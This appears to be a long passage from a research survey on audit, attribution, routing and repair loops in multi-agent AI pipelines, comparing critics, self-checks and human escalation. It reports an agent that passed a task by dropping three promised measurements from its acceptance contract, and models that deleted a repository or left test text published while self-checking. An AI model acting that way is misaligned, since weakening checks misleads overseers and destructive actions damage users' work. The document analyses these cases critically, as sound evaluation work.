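Changing the record an agent reads also doesn't change what happened. If the agent has already paid out a wrong refund, deleting the payment from its history doesn't bring the money back, and the agent would continue in a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of such an error requires either restoring the state from before it or changing the history and the outside state together.

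A team that plans to use a repair method on all runs, including good ones, needs to count the runs it breaks as well as those it rescues. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares two continuations from the same state, one with the recovery method and one without. The average effect is the share of runs that the method rescues minus the share that it breaks. If it rescues 20 runs in 100 and breaks 15, the gain is 5 percentage points.

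### What the tests require

This test requires restoring the state before the suspected step. Ma and colleagues needed about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's work to add this ability to a second agent framework, and that system had no outside environment to restore. Screen-based agents are harder, because a small difference in timing can put the replay out of step with the original run. *Lost in Recovery* retried such replays up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed, so its results may not apply to runs that are hard to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs reported for any of the methods they reviewed, including DoVer, CausalFlow and *Causal Agent Replay*.

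The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise success. A benchmark comes with the correct answer or final state, but a reviewer in a working pipeline often has only its own audit. If that audit accepts a $130 refund total, the placebo appears to succeed every time, and correcting the cap seems to make no difference.

Testing one suspected step with five continuations and five placebo replays means running the rest of the pipeline ten times. Canale and Soulis's study, including its pilots, took 6,258 continuations and 822 million input tokens. They found that using one continuation instead of five changed a model's average score by only 3.2 points, so a team that compares reviewers over many failures can save money by running just one, although a single continuation gives very little evidence about an individual failure.

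Running the placebo first can save work, since a failure that doesn't repeat may not need a diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, only three failures from 210 first attempts passed the check on repeated attempts. In placebo replays of those three, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time without any correction.

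## Where is a failure sent for repair, and when does repair stop?

Attribution identifies the stage that probably caused the failure, though the reviewer is often unsure. Routing then determines which stage runs again, what it may change and how many attempts it gets. Sending the failure to a stage after the one that caused it leaves the cause in place, while sending it too far back makes the pipeline repeat good work and may introduce errors into it.

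### Routing by kind of failure

The simplest router is a table. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, describe an agent that runs fluid simulations in a program called OpenFOAM. It plans the task, writes the configuration, runs the simulation, and extracts the requested quantities in a postprocessing stage. When a required check fails, or there is too little evidence to decide it, the agent looks for the earliest stage that could be responsible:

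| What the check finds | Stage that gets the failure | What may have to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A requested quantity is missing, but the simulation saved the data for it | Postprocessing | postprocessing |
| The simulation covers too little time | Run | run, postprocessing |
| A setting is wrong, for example in the mesh or at a boundary | Writing | writing, run, postprocessing |
| The task's requirements conflict | Planning | everything |

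These rules start from symptoms, which can mislead. In a simulation of flow through a square bend, the solver stopped normally at step 145 of the 500 requested because the configuration contained a rule, inherited from a tutorial, that ended the run once the solution had settled. The early stop looks like the second row, but repeating the run with the same settings would probably have stopped it at the same point. The agent went back to the writing stage, removed the rule and ran the simulation again. The new run reached step 500 and passed every check.

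In another task, the simulation finished, but the completion checker failed to detect this because the line giving the final time began with a space. A version of the system that could only retry the whole case got the same result. The full version removed the space from the log output, ran the case again and passed. The fault was in the checking rather than the simulation, and many routing tables have no option for sending a failure to the checker for repair.

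Yin and colleagues compared the versions on 63 tasks. Stage-by-stage repair produced 35 acceptable results, whole-case retries 32, and no repair 31. A gap of three tasks could easily be due to chance. Stage-by-stage repair completed 63 simulations, compared with 57 for whole-case retries and 51 for no repair, so repair mostly helped simulations reach the end. Some of the acceptance criteria compared the results with reference solutions that the agent never saw, and a router can't send a failure for repair if no check detects it.

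*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) applies similar rules to machine-learning experiments and sends each failure to the smallest phase that can deal with it. If a run's record or an output file is missing, the system regenerates only that evidence. It repairs the execution if the run didn't finish, and plans again if the task's scope is wrong.

The remaining rule is harder to defend. When a measured value falls outside its accepted range, the failure goes to "contract refinement", which revises the acceptance criteria. The range may be wrong, but the work may also have been done badly. In one task, the agent had promised eight measurements, and a check before execution found that the training code didn't record three of them. The retry dropped those three from the contract, and the task passed. A safer rule is to send the failure to the stage that did the work, unless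 the original request shows that the criterion was wrong.

Chen's results provide little evidence about the effect of the routing. EviBound verified seven of eight tasks and blocked the eighth before execution, but Chen ran each task only once and did not test a version with only the routing removed.

### Everything built on the old artifact is out of date

Suppose the extraction stage in the refund example corrects the cap from $50 to $500. The old plan, script, report and script test records still exist. If the pipeline treats any of these as current, the reviewer could accept a wrong total alongside a correct rules table, or credit the new script with a test that only the old one passed.

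*PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes training videos for robots. An agent reconstructs a real scene in a simulator and writes a controller for the robot, then a video model makes the simulated episodes look real. When an output is rejected, the pipeline can return to the earliest stage responsible for the failure. This starts a new "epoch", in which the earlier outputs of that stage and of every stage that depends on it no longer count. The system keeps the old attempts for inspection.

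A reroute budget limits the number of rewinds. Limits on individual stages may not be enough, because two stages could keep passing a case back and forth if every rewind reset their attempts.

Going back to an earlier stage can also mean redoing more work. In Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, getting from the recorded scene to an approved controller cost $21 on average, while simulating, rendering and reviewing one more episode cost $0.80. Redoing a bad rendering is therefore cheap, but an error in the reconstructed scene can invalidate the controller and every episode made with it.

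Without invalidation, a checker can accept evidence that is out of date. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system in which agents configure routers and a job is declared complete only if fresh observations support it. The researchers saved satisfactory observations from a working network and then introduced a fault. A checker that judged only the content of the old observations accepted them in all nine trials. EvidenceNet rejected them every time because it treats all earlier observations as stale after any successful configuration command.

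That rule repeats some checks unnecessarily. A pipeline could keep the results that a change can't have affected, but it would need a complete record of direct and indirect dependencies. When the dependencies are uncertain, it's safer to discard all the results.

### STAR: a quick fix or a search by replay

Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, combine auditing, attribution and routing in one procedure, published in May. The pipelines they repair diagnose faults in online services made of many small programs. A pipeline collects evidence, lists hypotheses, works out how the fault could have spread, and reports a ranked list of causes. STAR works as follows:

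1. Audit every stage. For example, does the evidence cover the moment when the trouble began, and does each proposed cause come before its effect? STAR combines the results into a weighted score, *S*.
2. Choose a route. If *S* reaches a threshold *τ*, accept the diagnosis. If it falls short by no more than a margin *ε*, use the fast path; otherwise, use the slow path.
3. On the fast path, patch the stage with the most severe finding once, and replay the later stages that depend on it.
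4. On the slow path, have a critic propose several patches for each stage. Try each patch by replaying the later stages, then audit the new result. Select the earliest stage where the best patch raises *S* by at least a set amount, *δ*.
5. Apply the patch and replay only the later stages. A patch to the evidence requires three stages to run again, while a patch to the final report requires none.
6. Audit again, up to a fixed number of rounds (three in the repair-count experiment).

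STAR departs from its search order in one case. If the analysis stage can't build any explanation that fits both the evidence and the connections between services, STAR goes back to collecting evidence, so that it doesn't use up its budget refining an explanation without the facts it needs.

Using GPT-5 on a public benchmark, STAR raised the share of cases with the right cause ranked first from 37.2% to 56.2% in one pipeline and from 23.8% to 48.7% in a weaker one. The gains were similar on real incidents from an electricity company's project management platform. The stronger pipeline's accuracy on the benchmark fell to 52.4% without the choice between fast and slow paths, and to 50.7% without the replay test for finding the stage.

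Wang and colleagues also report that STAR corrected 61.8% of the stronger pipeline's wrong diagnoses in one round and left 7.2% uncorrected after three. Those figures don't fit the accuracy above, because correcting 92.8% of the wrong diagnoses would have raised accuracy from 37.2% to about 95%, and it rose only to 56.2%. The repair figures probably cover only diagnoses already known to be wrong, with repair continuing until they are right. In normal use, STAR's own audit has to detect the error and decide when to stop. If so, the audit limits accuracy much more than the repair does.

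The search also has no placebo replay. It attributes any rise in the audit score to the patch, so a lucky continuation can make a harmless stage look responsible for the failure. The reported accuracy in identifying the responsible stage, 86.9% for the stronger pipeline on the benchmark, relies on a model's judgement too.

### Repair inside a frozen boundary

Routing can also limit what a repair may change. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) splits a programming task into subproblems before writing any code, and records which subproblem each piece of code belongs to. When a test fails, the system uses fixed rules to check first for an error message that points to a piece of code, then for a subproblem that exceeded its time or memory budget, then for an earlier local finding that fits the failure. It then selects one subproblem or a branch of related ones to repair. If the evidence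 supports neither, it makes no repair.

Code outside the selected boundary stays frozen but may still depend on what changed, so the system reruns all its development tests. It keeps the repair only if the results are strictly better, and otherwise restores the old program.

On 200 programming problems, 52 programs failed at first. AuditCoder attempted 44 repairs, of which 30 passed held-out tests and 14 ended in a rollback. Huang and colleagues also tracked 131 test results that had previously passed, and none became a failure. The boundaries contained 22% of the subproblems on average, but the accepted repairs changed about 56% of the lines of code, so a boundary that covers few of the plan's subproblems can still contain much of the program.

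The boundary didn't make repairs more successful. In a test on 100 programs, each with one planted fault, AuditCoder selected a boundary in 93 cases, and the boundary contained the fault in 88 of them. AuditCoder repaired 85 programs, compared with 86 and 87 for two systems that don't declare a boundary, and it used 8% to 13% more tokens per task. The boundary does give a team a record of what the repair was allowed to change and proof that the rest stayed the same.

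### Fixed rules or a model's decision

Fixed rules send the same evidence to the same place every time. A team can test them in advance and read them after an incident. They also prevent a producer from using persuasive text to get a failure sent to an easier stage. Fixed rules suit faults that the team can define precisely. In one EvidenceNet experiment, researchers altered 24 sets of observations to introduce four kinds of defect. Two verifier models accepted all 24 sets, while a checker with rules for those defects rejected them all.

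The argument for using a model is that the evidence often matches no rule or the wrong one. AuditCoder's rules found no supported boundary for eight of its 52 failures. In the square-bend simulation, a person or a model had to read the solver's log to see why the run was short. A model can do this for failures nobody anticipated.

A model may also apply a repair too widely. EvidenceNet uses a model to plan repairs. In the tests, each fault affected one router. All nine repairs worked, but each sent commands to all three routers.

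None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same failures, and systems mix them. EasyFoam's table is a set of instructions that a model interprets, and AuditCoder's fixed rules rely partly on model-written findings. It is sensible to use rules where the evidence identifies the stage, let a model propose a stage for the remaining failures, and test that proposal by replay before committing to it. In either case, permissions should stay fixed so that the model can choose where to send a failure but can't expand what the repair may change.

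### A critique has to say what to change

The producer also needs a usable account of the failure. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) examined the corrections that a debugging tool called AgentDebug gave to travel-planning agents. In 53% of cases, the correction only restated the error's label. The tool also blamed the first step in 60.4% of 874 cases, which would send most failures back to the beginning whatever their cause.

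A critic from another system, SE-Agent, had the opposite problem: its corrections prompted broad rewrites. Correcting a poor choice of flight could produce a new itinerary that lost correct sights or mealtimes from the old one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the critic wrongly flagged 95 plans, and its corrections lowered the score of 40 of them.

PIVOT's critique has four parts: the requirement the plan violates, where the violation appears, the step at which the plan lost its support, and what to do differently from that step on. In the refund example, a useful critique would go beyond the label "incorrect total": "The policy caps refunds at $500, but the rules table says $50. Correct that entry, then rebuild the plan, script and report."

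The agent applies the critique to its existing run and keeps the part before the error. This scored 5.6 percentage points higher than using the same critique to plan again from the original request.

Identifying what went wrong may be the most important part of the critique. In one experiment, the agent learned from the benchmark's checker exactly which requirements it had missed, but not how to meet them. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 98.3% of shopping tasks, compared with 55.8% when it had to find the missed requirements itself and 50.8% without PIVOT. A reviewer in a working pipeline doesn't have such a checker, but the gap suggests that the model could make most of the repairs once it knew exactly what was wrong.

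Zhang and colleagues also removed PIVOT's parts one at a time on travel planning. Removing the final check against all the requirements lowered scores by an average of 13.3 points across five models, while removing the part that locates the error lowered them by 4.2. Local repairs can each be sound and still produce a trip that exceeds the budget, so the final check has to cover the whole result.

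### How many attempts?

If each round of repair has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* rounds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 30%, three rounds succeed 65.7% of the time, because the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Each extra round adds less than the one before. A repair loop seldom meets the formula's conditions, though, because some faults are easy to repair and others are impossible with the information and tools the producer has. The table compares two invented sets of faults with the same first-round success rate:

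| Rounds allowed | Every fault has a 30% chance per round | Half have a 60% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 49.5% |

In the second set, a fault that has survived three rounds is almost certainly impossible to repair, so the chance that a fourth round repairs it is about 4%, not 30%.

AuditCoder's results look more like the second column. Its first round repaired 30 of 52 failures, or 58%. At that rate, fewer than two failures should remain after four independent rounds. In a separate test, 11 of 200 programs still failed even though the system could continue until four rounds in a row brought no improvement. Some of the 11 may have had no chance of repair because AuditCoder's rules prevented an attempt.

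STAR's figures, by contrast, fit the formula well. With a first-round rate of 61.8%, the formula predicts that 5.6% of the wrong diagnoses will remain after three rounds, and the actual figure was 7.2%. But that experiment continued until the diagnosis was right, which a working reviewer can't do.

Rounds also depend on each other because the producer sees its earlier attempts. A good critique can raise the chance of success in the next round, but a producer that holds on to its first idea may repeat the same mistake. To prevent this, PIVOT's instructions require the agent to say why a tool call failed and name a completely different approach, and they forbid it from repeating the same query.

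The formula leaves out wrong repairs that the reviewer accepts. Suppose each round has a 30% chance of producing a correct repair, which the reviewer always accepts, and the reviewer also accepts 20% of wrong repairs. After three rounds, 56% of cases end with a correct result, 26% end with an accepted error, and 18% remain unresolved. Even with unlimited rounds, only 68% would end correctly, because the reviewer might accept a wrong repair in any round.

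The right limit on repair rounds therefore depends on what a failed attempt can damage. EvidenceNet allows one round because its agents change a network's configuration, and repeated changes could do harm. With that one round, it repaired three kinds of fault in all nine trials, whereas all nine runs without repair failed. But limiting the number of rounds doesn't limit the size of each change, as the commands to all three routers show. A pipeline that works on a disposable copy can allow more attempts, particularly if it stops early when two rounds bring no new evidence.

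### What happens at the limit

A limit needs an outcome as well as a number. The systems differ in both:

| System | Limit | If the repair hasn't worked |
|---|---|---|
| EvidenceNet | one round | stop without declaring the job complete |
| AuditCoder | one round in the main test | restore the earlier program |
| STAR | three rounds in the repair-count experiment | return a short list of possible causes, with tests to tell them apart |
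| PIVOT | three plan revisions | give the best partial answer and note what is missing |
| EviBound | two retries per phase | send the case to a person |

Stopping the repair prevents a false report of success, but EvidenceNet has no rollback, so the settings from a failed repair may stay on the routers.

If the system can restore its earlier state, a rollback avoids that problem. AuditCoder did this correctly in all 14 cases, but the restored program is the one that originally failed the audit, so it still needs to be labeled as failed. A payment or an email can't be rolled back, so the pipeline should hold such actions until the reviewer accepts the work.

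Flagging a result helps when the recipient can act on the flag. An engineer can work through STAR's list of suspected causes and run the suggested tests. The flag is useless if the result goes to a payment script that processes the total without checking for the warning.

Asking a person works best when only a person can answer the question. In PyRUA-DataFarm, the agent may ask for help only about the user's intention, facts about the equipment, or access it can't obtain itself, and it has to list specific questions. It can't ask for help with missing code, because writing code is its job. In the refund case, the person should receive the sentence from the policy, the disputed table entry and a list of the repairs already tried, with all three payments on hold.

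## How much does independent review improve results, and what does it cost?

Every review and repair costs money that a team could instead spend on having the producer check its own work. In the most direct comparison of the two, a separate critic raised the share of tasks solved by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points and added at most 25% to the cost. Most self-checks produced smaller gains, and the best of them cost considerably more. The evidence from complete systems and everyday use is weaker because it rarely includes a test of the same system without its reviewer.

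### A critic compared with self-checks

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang et al.) tested 17 designs with seven coding models on two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified has bugs to fix in real software projects. Each model attempted each task three times under each design, and the benchmarks' own tests determined success. Without an added check, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

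The producer checks its own work in 13 of the designs, and a separate critic checks it in the other four. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without the check. The cost given for the requests to recheck is that of the best-scoring design.

| Design | Terminal-Bench: accuracy | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench: accuracy | SWE-bench: cost |
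|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Request to recheck at the end (5) | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Notice that the work isn't finished (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

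The notice that the work isn't finished is a bluff, because it tells the producer that an automatic check found the task incomplete when no check took place. On SWE-bench this worked almost as well as the best critic (6.2 points against 6.6), so the critic's main advantage there is that it costs less. The critic reopens a job only when it objects, whereas the bluff reopens every finished job, and on Terminal-Bench the producers then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps. The critic also ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, whose input tokens cost about a sixth as much as those of the most expensive producers.

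Self-checks can also break finished work. One task was to set up a server that publishes two branches of a website. Qwen3.7-Max, told to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the component that publishes the site. Kimi-K2.7-Code, asked to recheck its work, published test text on both branches and left it there. Both models passed the task without the extra check.

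Accuracy fell in 27 of the 112 combinations of model, benchmark and end-of-task self-check. With a critic, it fell in 5 of 56.

### Tests the producer had overlooked

Zhang and colleagues describe a case that shows how a critic can help. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing a network address. The pattern passed the model's own tests, but when the critic tried a line in which the date came before the address, the pattern found nothing. MiniMax rewrote it and passed. In its run without a critic, the model left the fault in and failed.

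In the other case, Qwen3.7-Max translated an account-keeping program from COBOL into Python. The critic tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The COBOL program stored balances without a sign, but the Python version wrote a minus sign, which made the record one character too long. Qwen reproduced the difference, corrected the number format and passed.

A model can find such faults without a critic. MiniMax found the same problem with the order when it received the bluff on the search-pattern task. A critic's correct finding can also come too late. GLM-5.2's critic confirmed that cancelled jobs didn't complete their clean-up, but the 45-minute limit ran out before the producer finished the repair.

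### What the critic should see

Zhang and colleagues compared a critic that saw only the task and the producer's changes with one that also saw the full record of the producer's reasoning and actions. Adding the full record raised the score on Terminal-Bench by about 2.5 points. On SWE-bench, it raised the score by one point with one set of critic instructions and lowered it by 2.7 points with the other. It also increased the critic's own cost by 29% to 43%.

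A third test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared two versions without knowing which one a critic had reviewed. The score is the percentage of comparisons the reviewed version won minus the percentage it lost. Critics that saw only the changes scored 21.2, or 23.8 when they had to look at the result on screen. Critics that saw the full record scored 13.2, or 21.6 when they had to look at the screen. The self-checks scored between −3.2 and +2.7.

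Most of the critics' lead on visual tasks comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between 71 and 92. The other six models averaged between 3.6 and 12.7, depending on the critic.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. That makes sense given the cost, but a team whose tasks resemble those in Terminal-Bench has reason to try the full record as well.

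### More rounds and more critics

More review improved the results further on Terminal-Bench, but with quickly diminishing returns:

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

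The second round added 2.9 points for 14 cents, and the next two together added half a point for 16 cents. Four critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, because the producer received all the objections together and revised its work once.

The averages hide large differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

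### How far these gains carry over

The gains were measured on a small, selected set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose 31 from Terminal-Bench and started with 30 from SWE-bench Verified. They selected tasks partly by how often models succeeded without any check, to get a mix of easy, uncertain and hard ones. Review has less room to improve results when a pipeline already solves nearly everything or fails for reasons no critic can fix.

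The results also vary by model. The largest drop with a critic was 3.4 points, about three attempts in 90, which could be chance. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points on SWE-bench. Without that model, the average gain on SWE-bench shrinks to between 1.9 and 4.8 points.

SWE-bench Verified is a doubtful yardstick too, because a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, like the SymPy patch in *SWE-ABS*.

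These tests all used a single agent to do the work. They show that a critic can improve a finished product, but they don't test whether a reviewer can find the faulty stage of a pipeline and send the failure there.

Not every experiment finds a gain from independent review. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a test in which agents reviewed code and other agents acted on the comments. The average score didn't change significantly.

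### Argus: 43 tasks sent back

*Argus* (Li, Wen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a manager, a planner, an engineer that does the work, and a reviewer. The system solved about 78% of the 731 software repair tasks it was given from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, compared with about 59% for the same model in an ordinary coding tool, and used 1.41 times as many tokens. The reviewer examined 466 of the tasks, and the engineer checked the other 265 itself.

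Of the 466, the reviewer accepted 388 at the first review and declared 35 blocked, meaning the system couldn't complete them. It sent 43 back, and 34 of those then passed the official test.

The 79% rescue rate (34 of 43) may overstate the reviewer's effect, because some of the 43 may have been correct before the revision and others might have passed on a second attempt without any review. Even if the reviewer was responsible for all 34, they make up 4.7% of the tasks, about a quarter of the system's 19-point lead. Planning, stored experience from earlier tasks and extra computation may account for the rest.

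Comparing the reviewed tasks with the self-checked ones wouldn't isolate the reviewer's effect either, because the system didn't assign tasks to review at random. The reviewed tasks used 2.75 times as many input tokens and 1.8 times as much working time. The review itself accounts for part of the difference, but *Argus* also interprets this as evidence that the harder tasks went to the reviewer. If the reviewed tasks had a lower pass rate, their difficulty could explain it.

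The study doesn't count how many accepted tasks were wrong, but its totals give a rough minimum. With a success rate of 78%, about 160 tasks failed. At most 35 of these were blocked, and nine failed after revision. That leaves at least 115 or so failures among the 653 tasks that the reviewer accepted immediately or the engineer checked itself, or more than one in six of those tasks. The totals don't show how many of those failures the reviewer had seen, so its recall is unknown, unlike that of the reviewer from another model family in Tanveer's pilot.

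### EAIR: repairs that face a retest

*EAIR* measures the steps of an audit-and-repair loop in five simulated company workflows. An auditor reads the record of a run and reports what went wrong. After the problem is repaired and the repair is reviewed, the workflow runs again. In one of the workflows, several service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limits, but the total exceeds the company's cap.

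The auditor reviewed 100 records and flagged all 44 that contained the target failure. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Those problems may be real, because the auditor could report any broken rule, but someone would still have to spend time examining them.

The auditor had to cite specific steps from the record to support each finding. With a simple free-text prompt instead, the same model flagged 43 of the 44 failures and 42 of the other 56 records. The stricter format hardly changed recall, but it made the reports much easier to check. In that format, 80 of 81 findings cited evidence that could be located in the record, compared with 42 of 87 with the free-text prompt. The choice of model affected recall more. Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18 of the 44 failures with the same strict format.

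The reviewer approved the five repairs after one to four rounds each. In 100 new runs, 20 for each repaired workflow, the target failure occurred 3 times. The first 100 records contained 44 failures, but the drop doesn't measure improvement because the researchers had selected those records to include a certain number of failures.

The failure rates from the main experiments are a better reference, although they cover ten models and the retest used only one. Payments exceeded the compensation cap in 78.3% of the original runs, and even the best models exceeded it in a third of their runs. After the repair, payments exceeded the cap in none of the 20 retest runs, which is a clear improvement.

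In another workflow, an email wrongly told the customer that a discount had been approved or was awaiting approval. This happened in 25.3% of the original runs and in 3 of 20 runs (15%) after the repair, a difference too small to show that the repair helped. The reviewer had approved that repair in the first round, so its approval could not replace rerunning the workflow. The main experiments did not test the loop without the reviewer, so the reviewer's own contribution is unknown.

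### One harness in several fields

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* tests a system with a planner, workers and a reviewer that compares the result with the user's original request. The system passed 83 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at $2.17 each, but the direct comparisons cover fewer tasks. On nine of those tasks, the model passed every one both with and without the system. On 74 software repairs, the system solved 82.4% and the reference 81.1%, a difference of one task.

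The most informative comparison covers 53 medical questions from clinicians. With Claude Fable 5 as the main model, the average score rose from 52.9 to 72.8, but the median change was a drop of 1.5 points. Five questions accounted for almost two-thirds of the average gain. The average cost rose from $0.29 to $2.13 per question, and the time rose from about 35 seconds to nearly seven minutes. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score fell by 1.1 points while the cost rose from $0.16 to $1.16.

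This is partly because the benchmark penalises long answers. Before the penalty, the Fable version of the system met more of the doctors' criteria on 17 questions, fewer on four and the same on 32. After the penalty, it scored higher on 20 and lower on 33. These comparisons test the planner, the instructions and the reviewer together, so they can't show what the reviewer adds.

Individual runs show that independent review can both help and harm. In one database task, a worker's faster query printed the same 500 rows as the original. The reviewer also checked the data types and found that two columns contained text instead of whole numbers. A worker corrected them, and the task passed.

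In a task with a Windows virtual machine, the desktop worked until the reviewer tested the keyboard and restarted the machine. A worker then restored the display but reported that the interface no longer responded properly. The official tests still passed, so the score doesn't reflect the damage. A reviewer that isn't allowed to edit the work can still damage it by testing it, which is a reason to run disruptive tests on a copy.

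### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic sells a code review service that it also uses on its own code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a team of agents that examines each proposed change to a program. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though more comments don't necessarily mean more real faults found. InfoQ (2026) reports that a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, far more than the cents that Zhang and colleagues' critic cost.

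In October, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang of Anthropic described how the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reviews its own changes. A passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Willison (2026), compares the new kind of review to a spellchecker that runs during writing. Claude has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before a person looks at them. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, summarises the whole process:

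1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on each finding, and only the findings that survive reach the author.
3. A separate security review blocks the change while any of its findings remain open.
4. The automatic tests must pass.
5. A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change.
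6. The change enters a queue and reaches users in stages.
7. If something goes wrong, the team can quickly restore the earlier version.

An agent's approval never counts as human approval, and people stay involved in risky areas such as billing. The reviewer stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Before that limit existed, one change went through more than 50 rounds in a night. As paddo points out, all the reviewing agents are Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code, so the reviewers may share the author's blind spots.

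Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged into the product more than doubled, and the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number of merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes in total.

This before-and-after comparison can't show that the reviewing agents caused the fall. The models that write the code may have improved over the same months, or the team may have made more small, safe changes. Faults in September's changes may also have had less time to surface. Counting reversals also misses some faults, because a team can repair a faulty change with another one instead of reversing it. To measure the reviewers' effect, Anthropic would have to compare similar changes from the same months with and without the AI review, ideally choosing at random which ones to review.

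## When does a reviewer do more harm than good?

Independent review raised average accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' coding tests, although a few models did worse with a critic. A reviewer does net harm when its false rejections lead the producer to break correct results more often than its valid rejections lead the producer to fix wrong ones. This depends partly on how good the work was before review, so a reviewer that helps a weak pipeline can make a strong one worse.

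### The net change in accuracy

Suppose a reviewer checks each output once, the producer gets one chance to revise whatever the reviewer rejects, and all other outputs stay as they are. Five quantities then determine the change in accuracy:

- *a* is the share of outputs that are correct before the review.
- *r* is the reviewer's recall, the share of wrong outputs it rejects.
- *f* is the chance that the producer repairs a wrong output after a rejection.
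- *q* is the false-rejection rate, the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects.
- *d* is the chance that the producer ruins a correct output after a false rejection.

Wrong outputs make up 1 − *a* of the total. The reviewer rejects a share *r* of them, and the producer repairs a share *f* of those, so the gain is (1 − *a*)·*r*·*f*. By the same reasoning, the loss is *a*·*q*·*d*. The net change is

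(1 − *a*)·*r*·*f* − *a*·*q*·*d*.

A false acceptance doesn't lower accuracy, because the output was already wrong, but it limits how much the reviewer can improve accuracy. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy either.

### A pilot with three reviewers

Tanveer's pilot on 100 olympiad problems provides numbers for the formula. The producer was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and three reviewers checked the same 100 solutions: the producer's own model, a model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and a weak model (Llama 3.1 8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, the producer received the critique and revised its answer once.

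| | Self-review | Another family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (*r*) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Of those, repaired (*f*) | 9 of 41 (22%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 0 of 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (*q*) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Of those, ruined (*d*) | 3 of 18 (17%) | 0 of 1 | – |
| Net change in accuracy | +6 points | +12 points | 0 |
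| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

For self-review, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.854 × 0.220 − 0.52 × 0.346 × 0.167, which is 0.09 − 0.03, or a gain of 6 percentage points. That gain wasn't statistically significant, while the other reviewer's 12-point gain was. The difference between the two reviewers wasn't significant either.

Self-review found the most errors but also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. In one problem, the producer correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer argued that some of them must coincide, and the producer changed its answer to 7. The weak reviewer doubled the cost without changing any answers. It often restated the solution fluently and declared it correct.

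The pilot used one producer and one kind of problem. Because of a limit on input size, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have missed errors in earlier steps or objected to steps they couldn't see.

### Why the same reviewer can harm a better producer

As starting accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to break. The next table uses self-review's rates from the pilot and changes only the starting accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

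| Starting accuracy | Gain from repairs | Loss from damage | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 9.0 | 3.0 | +6.0 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 4.0 | +1.6 |
| 76.5% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.5 | −4.5 |

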